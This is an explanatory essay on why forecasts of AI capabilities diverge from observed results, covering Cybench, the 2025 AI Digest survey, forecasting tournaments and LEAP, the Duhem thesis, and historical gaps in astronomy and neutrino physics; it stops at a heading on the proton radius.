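# Gaps between forecast and observed AI capabilities, and how they close

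## What is a gap between forecast and observed capability, and what can close it?

A forecast gap is a difference between a predicted and an observed value that is larger than the stated uncertainty of either. In AI, the predicted value is usually a test score or the date by which systems will be able to do some kind of work. Forecasters have underestimated test scores, while forecasts based on test scores have overestimated what systems do in practice.

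A survey by AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers and demonstrations, gives a simple example. Around the start of 2025, its median respondent expected the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, to reach 62% by the end of the year. The result was 82%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, so the forecast was too low by eight tasks. The gap is hard to explain because each percentage depends on several things that could have gone wrong separately.

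### What goes into the two numbers

A prediction depends on a theory, inputs, and auxiliary assumptions. The theory is the rule that turns inputs into a prediction. It may be a detailed model of how research progresses or a straight line through last year's scores. The inputs are quantities such as the latest score, expected spending, or compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). If the theory is sound but an input's actual value differs from the one the forecaster used, the forecaster has made an input error. Auxiliary assumptions are background beliefs that connect the theory to something people can check, for example that the test works or that companies will publish their results.

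The Cybench forecast had problems with its theory, its auxiliary assumptions and its inputs. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had left and guessed at two main causes. Some respondents had relied on how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating the existing trend, which is a weakness of theory. Many also assumed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, since these would suggest skill at cyberattacks and invite scrutiny. This auxiliary assumption was wrong. The input error came from the survey materials. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the materials gave the best score so far as 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's model o1. A respondent who expected a rise of 27 points would have answered 72% from the correct starting point, which would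 have halved the miss. It is unknown how many respondents reasoned that way.

The observed 82% also depends on which tasks Cybench includes. Cybench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a secret string. A program checks the string and awards 1 or 0. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest. The models of 2024, working without hints, solved only tasks that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. If the set had included more tasks that people solve quickly, the same models would have scored higher.

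The scoring rule can affect a benchmark result as much as the model does. Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 60% of Cybench tasks with one attempt at each, and 76.5% when a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. One run covered 39 of the 40 tasks and the other covered 37, but the extra attempts probably account for most of the difference. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction-market question that copies the survey's terms, allows up to ten attempts.

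Observed capability also depends on the test software. A language model only produces text, so testers surround it with a harness, which supplies tools, memory and prompts and sets the number of attempts. The harness that Zhang and colleagues built let the model write a command, ran the command on a Linux machine, returned the output and repeated the cycle, keeping the last three exchanges in memory. When they added a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than in the standard set-up and GPT-4o did worse, so no single harness was best for both.

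Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. With too little of it, a model scores below its real ability. When outside testers examined Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, its results on cybersecurity tasks were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic therefore treats those results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

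### Measures that outlast a single test

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Cybench saturated quickly. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials. A forecaster who wants to follow progress over several years needs a scale that extends to higher levels of capability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one measure of AI capability. Epoch AI estimates a single score for each model from results on many benchmarks, so even models with no benchmarks in common can be compared. Like an IQ score, the ECI summarises performance across tests and has a zero set by convention, so a model at 150 is not one and a half times as capable as a model at 100.

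A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers get the human times by timing people, called baseliners, as they do the tasks. A 50% time horizon of one hour means that the model should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs.

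Other forecasters start from resources and use scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's performance to its size, training data or training compute. "Performance" here often means pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. But people mostly care about downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, and a law that predicts loss accurately may be little help in predicting performance on them. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems and publishes time horizons, points out that pretraining loss misses gains from later training, including those behind reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer). Its survey of forecasters therefore defined progress by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the relative economic value of models.

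### Which part is wrong?

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Deriving a prediction also requires other theories, beliefs about the instruments and assumptions about the surroundings. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or something else used to derive the prediction is wrong, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

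Gillies (1995) explains in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that if a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then T and A cannot both be true. This does not show whether T itself is false. For Cybench, T might be a trend line, while A includes a starting score of 35%, a reliable grader and companies' readiness to publish. Given the observed 82%, the trend line and these assumptions cannot all be correct.

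Astronomy has examples of both outcomes. In the nineteenth century, Newton's theory gave the wrong orbits for Uranus and Mercury, and the two anomalies looked much alike until astronomers searched for unseen planets that could explain them. For Uranus, the fault was in an auxiliary assumption about the number of planets, because the calculation left out Neptune. The planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit did not exist, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's.

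Gillies does not think Duhem's claim covers every hypothesis. Kepler's first law holds that planets move in ellipses, and enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it directly. A bare forecast such as "62% by December" can be refuted just as directly. Duhem's problem arises afterwards, when the forecaster has to decide what to change before making the next forecast.

Logic alone does not settle that decision, and Duhem left it to what he called scientists' "good sense". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later went further, arguing that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of their other beliefs. A forecaster who blames the benchmark after every miss is making this kind of change. The excuse is credible only if someone can check the benchmark independently of the miss, as astronomers could check for Neptune by looking for it.

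### Chance, and five ways to close a gap

Some forecasts miss by chance. A person who gives an 80% interval, a range meant to contain the true value with 80% probability, should expect to be wrong one time in five. Epoch AI found that 70% of the 130 valid intervals for Cybench contained the result, so those respondents had no forecast gap in the strict sense. Across the survey's five benchmarks, the share averages about 81%, close to the expected 80%. Cybench could therefore be the one question in five that a well-calibrated group gets wrong. The evidence is thin, though, because all 130 intervals were checked against the same result, and one unexpectedly strong model could make many of them miss together. Chance is the first explanation to consider, because a forecaster who changes a sound theory after an unlucky result makes the next forecast worse.

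If chance does not explain the miss, measurement error may, though better measurement does not always narrow the gap. Anthropic found that its grading had marked some successful Cybench answers as wrong, so earlier published scores may be too low. Correcting them would widen the gap. The survey's 82% matches Anthropic's single-attempt score for Claude Opus 4.5. If the number came from there, fixing the grader and using the ten permitted attempts would both tend to move the result further from 62%.

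The forecaster corrects the inputs by rerunning the same rule with the right quantities, as in the step from 35% to 45% above. The forecaster keeps the theory and learns to watch its inputs more closely.

Revising the theory is the way to close a gap that takes the most work, and it is the easiest to do badly, because anyone can adjust a rule after the fact so that it would have produced the observed value. We can tell whether the new rule is better only by checking predictions made with it before the results are known.

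Some gaps close with time. If a forecast of 80% by December comes true the following June, the gap has closed, and the forecaster was right about the level but wrong about the date. Waiting helps only when the forecast was higher than the observed value. It could not close the gap for the Cybench respondents, because the observed value had already passed their forecast.

Finally, someone may redefine the question. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework that contained the ratings, and the question ended without an answer. Binksmith and colleagues expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to end the same way, since OpenAI had changed how it tracked them, but Epoch AI's later table records a "Yes". A new definition can improve on a poor one,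 but it doesn't change whether the original prediction was right. Redefining the question hides the gap without closing it, unless someone works out both the forecast and the outcome under the new definition.

### A 20-point miss, divided

An invented example shows how several faults combine. In January a forecaster studies a benchmark of 100 tasks on which the best model scores 20%. Her theory is that every doubling of training compute adds 5 points. She expects four doublings during the year, so she predicts a score of 40%. In December the best model scores 60%.

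An investigation finds three faults. Developers doubled compute six times, each doubling added 6 points, and an error introduced into the grading program during the summer gives credit for four tasks that no model has solved.

| Step | Doublings | Points per doubling | Score | Part of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 4 | 5 | 40% | |
| Correct compute | 6 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |
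| Correct growth rate | 6 | 6 | 56% | 6 points |
| Add the grading error | 6 | 6 | 60% | 4 points |

How the gap divides between the two errors depends partly on which one the investigators correct first. If they correct the growth rate before the compute, the rate accounts for 4 points and the compute for 12. Two points arise only because both errors occurred, and no calculation can assign them to one error or the other.

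Now suppose that nobody investigates. The forecaster trusts the grader and still believes that compute doubled four times, so she concludes that each doubling adds 10 points. The next year, she knows in advance that compute will double only twice, and she predicts 80%. The true score is 68%, and the faulty grader shows 72%. She now overestimates the score, after underestimating it last year, because she blamed her theory for errors that came mostly from the grader and her count of doublings.

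### Scores and real work

All of these cases compare a forecast score with an actual score. There can also be a gap between what people infer from a score about a system's ability to do real work and how it performs there, so an accurate forecast of the score can still mislead about the work. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert's solution. But Epoch AI warns that the RE-Bench tasks are unusually clean, with good feedback and few things going on at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A high score therefore does not imply that AI systems could take over the research.

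Anthropic described such a gap for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model did very well on tasks precise enough to be formal tests, but after extensive daily use the company judged that it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Several early claims said that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, but when colleagues followed up, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress through AI assistance would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, where uplift is the factor by which that assistance speeds up a person's or an organisation's work.

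These are Anthropic's judgements about its own model, and they helped determine whether the model crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic conceded that outsiders would find it hard to inspect the basis for its conclusion. This difficulty is common when comparing benchmark scores with real work. Testers can regrade a disputed benchmark result, but real work often has no agreed measurement to compare with the forecast, so someone has to build one before anyone can tell how large the gap is.

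## How far off have forecasts of AI progress been, and in which direction?

Most AI forecasts that have been scored concern benchmark results, company revenue or poll answers, because people can look these values up. The record begins in 2021. Forecasts were far too low on mathematics and revenue, close on several other benchmarks, and too high on public concern about AI.

### The first scored forecasts

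In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up a contest to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became the standard cases. MATH is a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark tested video recognition, and the fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, tested how well image classifiers cope with pictures altered to fool them.

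*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts for June 2022 with the results. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also beat the forecast, though by less, while adversarial CIFAR-10 fell somewhat short of the predicted 70.4%.

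Timing explains much of the size of the MATH miss. Google released its 50.3% result on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, when the best score was about 7%, the same forecast would have been almost six points too high. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have covered the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, for a MATH forecast made in software without this limit. That forecast put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026.

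A year later the errors were smaller. Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and by June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) places that result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. The MATH result fell within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but they missed badly on MMLU for the second year running.

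The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in AI or another field and others superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of past predictions). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened on four AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

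| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Outdated information probably explains part of the superforecasters' early pessimism. In the first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had failed to predict Google's jump to 50%. Steinhardt points out that some may have run out of time, and that the experts may simply have heard of the result before they answered. The superforecasters raised their forecasts before the final round, but not by enough, as the table shows.

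The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So their low AI forecasts did not come from a general habit of underrating technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

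The institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of several risks up to 2100. The experts' better results on AI benchmarks therefore give little reason to prefer their estimates of catastrophic risk to the other group's. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

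### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey, which produced the Cybench forecast, had 421 respondents, recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group expected fast progress, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
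|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
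| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the interval figure in that row may reflect the lower number.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast combined two errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the final result. The median after it was around 10% too high, because respondents reacted too strongly to one impressive model. The combined median was 40%.

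Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, but Epoch AI considers the reasoning behind them sound. Companies were optimising for the benchmark, its tasks suited reasoning models, and scores often rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI could not explain why the score stopped near 81%, and doubted that flawed questions were the cause.

Some of the best forecasters also overestimated benchmark scores. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before o3 was announced. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, came tenth but did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he overestimated progress. His colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen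 did worst on RE-Bench, where they also predicted more progress than occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The revenue forecast was the worst in the survey, partly because the question gave a starting figure that was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by December the three-company total was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which gives about $22 billion from the later base. This correction removes around 40% of the miss. The rest comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 during the year. Cotra, whose forecast was almost the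 same at $17 billion, likewise concluded that with the right base she would have been "only somewhat too bearish".

Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to high, which it did. Those who explained their answers mostly doubted that a model could devise a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But under OpenAI's definition, a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and these respondents underestimated how soon a model would do that. Events given a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this is weaker evidence of a forecast gap than the revenue figure.

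### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes over 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy experts, along with 60 superforecasters. The institute also surveys members of the public.

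One of the panel's clearest misses so far concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. But the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the panel expected for 2026. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total that AI systems could solve.

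In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

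In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own LEAP forecasts in October. In August 2025, he had been more optimistic than most of the panel, predicting 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but he reports a score of 53% at the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a 15-problem set. His other three forecasts, on time horizons, AI use at work and revenue, were within his intervals or on course to be.

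Revenue again grew faster than most people predicted. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Cotra forecast $110 billion for December, including xAI. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may have been too high.

In January 2026 Cotra also listed ten tasks, two in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Her interim review in Planned Obsolescence (2026), dated 13 August and done with a good deal of help from two AI models, looks like this:

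| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film: not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make ten hours of a high-quality text game: not yet |
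| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra estimates that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She also admits that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI systems. Progress is uneven, as the table shows. AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, but she couldn't find a clear case of one organising a birthday party from start to finish.

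### Unsolved mathematics

Forecasts about research mathematics may prove to be the furthest off on record. In December 2024 a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. LEAP's experts were more optimistic, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve such a problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

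In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The claim is unconfirmed, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the researchers' median forecast on Millennium problems was about 28 years too late. If it fails, that forecast can't be scored yet.

By August 2026, Cotra had counted more than a dozen open questions for which AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples that formal proof-checking software had verified. OpenAI has since claimed hundreds more. These problems are less famous than Navier–Stokes, so they don't settle the survey question, but they already show a smaller error, since AI systems are producing new mathematics decades before the typical researcher expected a major result.

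### Where forecasters expected too much

The clearest overestimate in the 2025 survey was of public concern. Respondents expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, to 2%. It rose by about half, to 0.625%. Some of those who forecast more than 5% had expected lost jobs and worries about AI safety to alarm the public. Cotra's forecast was also too high. Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a round number, and the values are so small that we can infer little from an error of 1.4 percentage points about how well respondents understood public opinion. Even so, respondents who correctly expected AI to advance quickly wrongly expected the public to react quickly too. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and so far they have been right.

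Company leaders have tended to promise too much too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18. He calls this a small error, but 18 months is three times as long as promised. In terms of speed, that is a larger error than Cotra's, who thinks she underestimated progress in 2026 by 30% to 50%. But the delay is at most a year, while forecasters who expected a mathematical breakthrough in the 2050s may have missed by decades.

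Many such claims are too vague to score. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon", which sets no deadline. When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that two or three people with AI might run such a company in about two and a half years, Altman agreed and thought it could happen sooner. LEAP set a stricter test, asking experts when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. That doesn't contradict Altman, since LEAP's companies must be worth ten times as much. However, Murphy and colleagues find that most LEAP forecasts imply much less progress than lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Optimists have sometimes been closer than skeptics. Todd names Eric Schmidt,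 the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, pure fantasy.

One optimistic forecast has turned out about right. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. De Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. On Metaculus, the professionals still led in the summer of 2026 by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this lead was far from statistically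 significant, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual program. AI is now roughly level with skilled human forecasters but not yet ahead, as the trend-followers predicted it would be by 2027.

### Does everyone underestimate AI?

According to Todd's title, almost everyone underestimated progress. The low forecasts are weaker evidence for this than their number suggests, because many of them failed for the same reason. Epoch AI found that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they measure a single capability. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, which describes forecasting contests between people and programs on Metaculus, calls such correlations an unsolved problem in assessing forecasters.

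The 2022 tournament shows how much this matters. Suppose that the four AI outcomes were independent. The probability that the superforecasters gave to all four together would then be the product of the four separate figures:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000.

If the outcomes were instead as closely linked as possible, the least likely one could happen only if the other three did too, and the joint probability would equal the smallest figure, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and about 1 in 12. Language models drove progress on all four benchmarks, so the joint probability is probably closer to the linked figure. The superforecasters were still badly surprised, but the four results count as something closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

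Scoring forecasts early also makes low ones easier to detect than high ones. A record score can rise but never fall, so by October 2026 a year-end forecast may already have proved too low, but it cannot yet have proved too high. Both of Todd's misses were year-end forecasts of record scores. The Olympiad question has a similar bias. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which an AI would win gold, and if none had won, the question would still be open and would not count towards the 9.7% average.

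Exercises that score every question on a fixed date avoid this bias, and their results are more mixed. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, three forecasts were too low and one was too high. His own forecasts a year later were slightly off in opposite directions. Of the five benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey, two were clearly too low, one was somewhat too high and two were almost exact. The survey's forecast of AI revenue was far too low, which is the best evidence outside benchmarks that forecasters underestimate AI.

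The choice of forecasters matters too. In early 2025 the AI Digest respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and were right. Months later, Todd predicted only 32% for a date a year later than theirs, and even that was above most of the LEAP panel. Superforecasters are not always the most cautious group. When LEAP asked in spring 2026 when a model would first reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

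## How did long-running gaps in physics and astronomy close?

Physics and astronomy have had gaps between prediction and observation that lasted for decades, and researchers now agree on what caused several of them. Most gaps between AI forecasts and results are only a few years old, and people still disagree about the causes of many.

Physicists express the size of such a gap in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two values by their combined uncertainty. If errors follow a normal distribution and researchers have estimated their size correctly, a difference of more than three standard deviations should occur by chance about once in 370 comparisons, and a difference of more than five about once in 1.7 million.

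### Neptune, Vulcan and Planet X

In 1821, the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables predicting the position of Uranus, based on Newton's law of gravity and the masses of the known planets. Uranus soon strayed from the predictions. The error was a small fraction of the Moon's apparent width but too large to blame on the telescopes, and it persisted for about 25 years. Bouvard suspected that an eighth planet was pulling on Uranus. Others wondered whether Newton's law failed at great distances from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September 1846, and Galle found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted position.

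Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, mostly because the other planets pull on it. In 1859 Le Verrier showed that it turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds, or about 0.012 degrees, per century. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of asteroids close to the Sun. When an amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet that year, Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's result, Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds from general relativity, which had no adjustable quantity he could have tuned to fit Mercury.

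Another gap, in the orbit of Uranus, came from an error in the value used for Neptune's mass. After the discovery of Neptune, small discrepancies still seemed to remain in Uranus's orbit, and the American astronomer Percival Lowell predicted another planet, which he called Planet X. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto during the search, which looked like a second success for Le Verrier's method. But the discovery of Pluto's moon in 1978 let astronomers calculate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to disturb Uranus noticeably. In 1989 the Voyager 2 spacecraft flew past Neptune and provided a better value for that planet's mass, about half a percent lower than the old one. The discrepancies disappeared when astronomers used the new mass in the calculation.

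No one could tell from the discrepancies alone which of these faults was responsible, as Duhem's problem implies. Vulcan was a reasonable guess in 1859, since the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune 13 years earlier. Pluto shows that independent evidence has to match the explanation closely. Astronomers found a planet, but it was too light to have caused the effect.

### Solar neutrinos

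The Sun's nuclear reactions produce neutrinos, particles that almost always pass straight through the Earth. In the 1960s the astrophysicist John Bahcall used a model of the Sun's interior to calculate how many a detector should catch. Raymond Davis built the detector, a large tank of chlorine-rich cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine, where a neutrino would occasionally turn a chlorine atom into argon. From 1968 onwards he found about a third as many neutrinos as Bahcall had predicted, a gap that lasted until 2002.

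Later detectors of other designs also recorded too few neutrinos, which suggested that the shortfall was not just due to Davis failing to count some of the argon atoms. The size of the shortfall also depended on the neutrinos' energy. *Neutrino Observations from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* describes the two remaining explanations: the solar models were incomplete, or neutrinos changed type on their way to Earth. Neutrinos come in three types (electron, muon and tau), and the Sun produces only the electron type. As *Review of Solar Neutrino Experiments* points out, the detectors then in use were mainly sensitive to that type, so a neutrino that had changed would usually have gone undetected.

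A slightly cooler solar core would also have explained the shortfall, because production of the most detectable neutrinos rises steeply with temperature. Helioseismology, the study of vibrations on the Sun's surface, made this less likely. The vibrations depend on how fast sound travels through the interior, and the measured speeds agreed closely with the solar model. This made it more likely that the neutrinos' behavior explained the shortfall, but it didn't show what happened to them.

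The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, two kilometres underground in an Ontario mine, could test both explanations. It held 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, in which each hydrogen nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton. An electron neutrino can turn that neutron into a proton and release an electron. A neutrino of any type can split the nucleus and release the neutron. Physicists could count both reactions and compare the number of electron neutrinos with the total number of neutrinos. A fault in the solar model would have lowered both numbers in the same proportion, while a change of type would have lowered only the number of electron neutrinos.

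Ahmad, Allen and colleagues analysed 2,928 events from 306 days of data in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*. The observatory could not tell which reaction produced each event, so they separated the reactions statistically, using the events' energy, direction and position. The results below are in millions of neutrinos per square centimetre per second.

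| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Electron neutrinos | 1.76 |
| Muon and tau neutrinos | 3.41 |
| All types, measured | 5.09 |
| All types, predicted by the solar model | 5.05 |

Electron neutrinos made up 35% of the total, close to the third that Davis had found, although his detector also responded to neutrinos of lower energy. The count of other types was 5.3 standard deviations above zero. That result came from comparing reactions within one tank, so it didn't depend on the solar model's prediction. Because the prediction was uncertain by up to 20%, the match between 5.09 and 5.05 is less impressive than it looks. When Ahmad and colleagues dropped their assumption about the neutrinos' energy spectrum, the measured total rose to 6.42, with an uncertainty of about 1.7. This still agreed with the model but was a weaker test of it.

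McDonald, in *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory Results*, called this a clear answer to the solar neutrino problem. It required a change to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, in which neutrinos had no mass and could not change type. Bahcall's theory of the Sun survived. The mistake was in an assumption about what neutrinos do after they leave the Sun, which was auxiliary to his theory but part of the one particle physicists had to revise.

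### The radius of the proton

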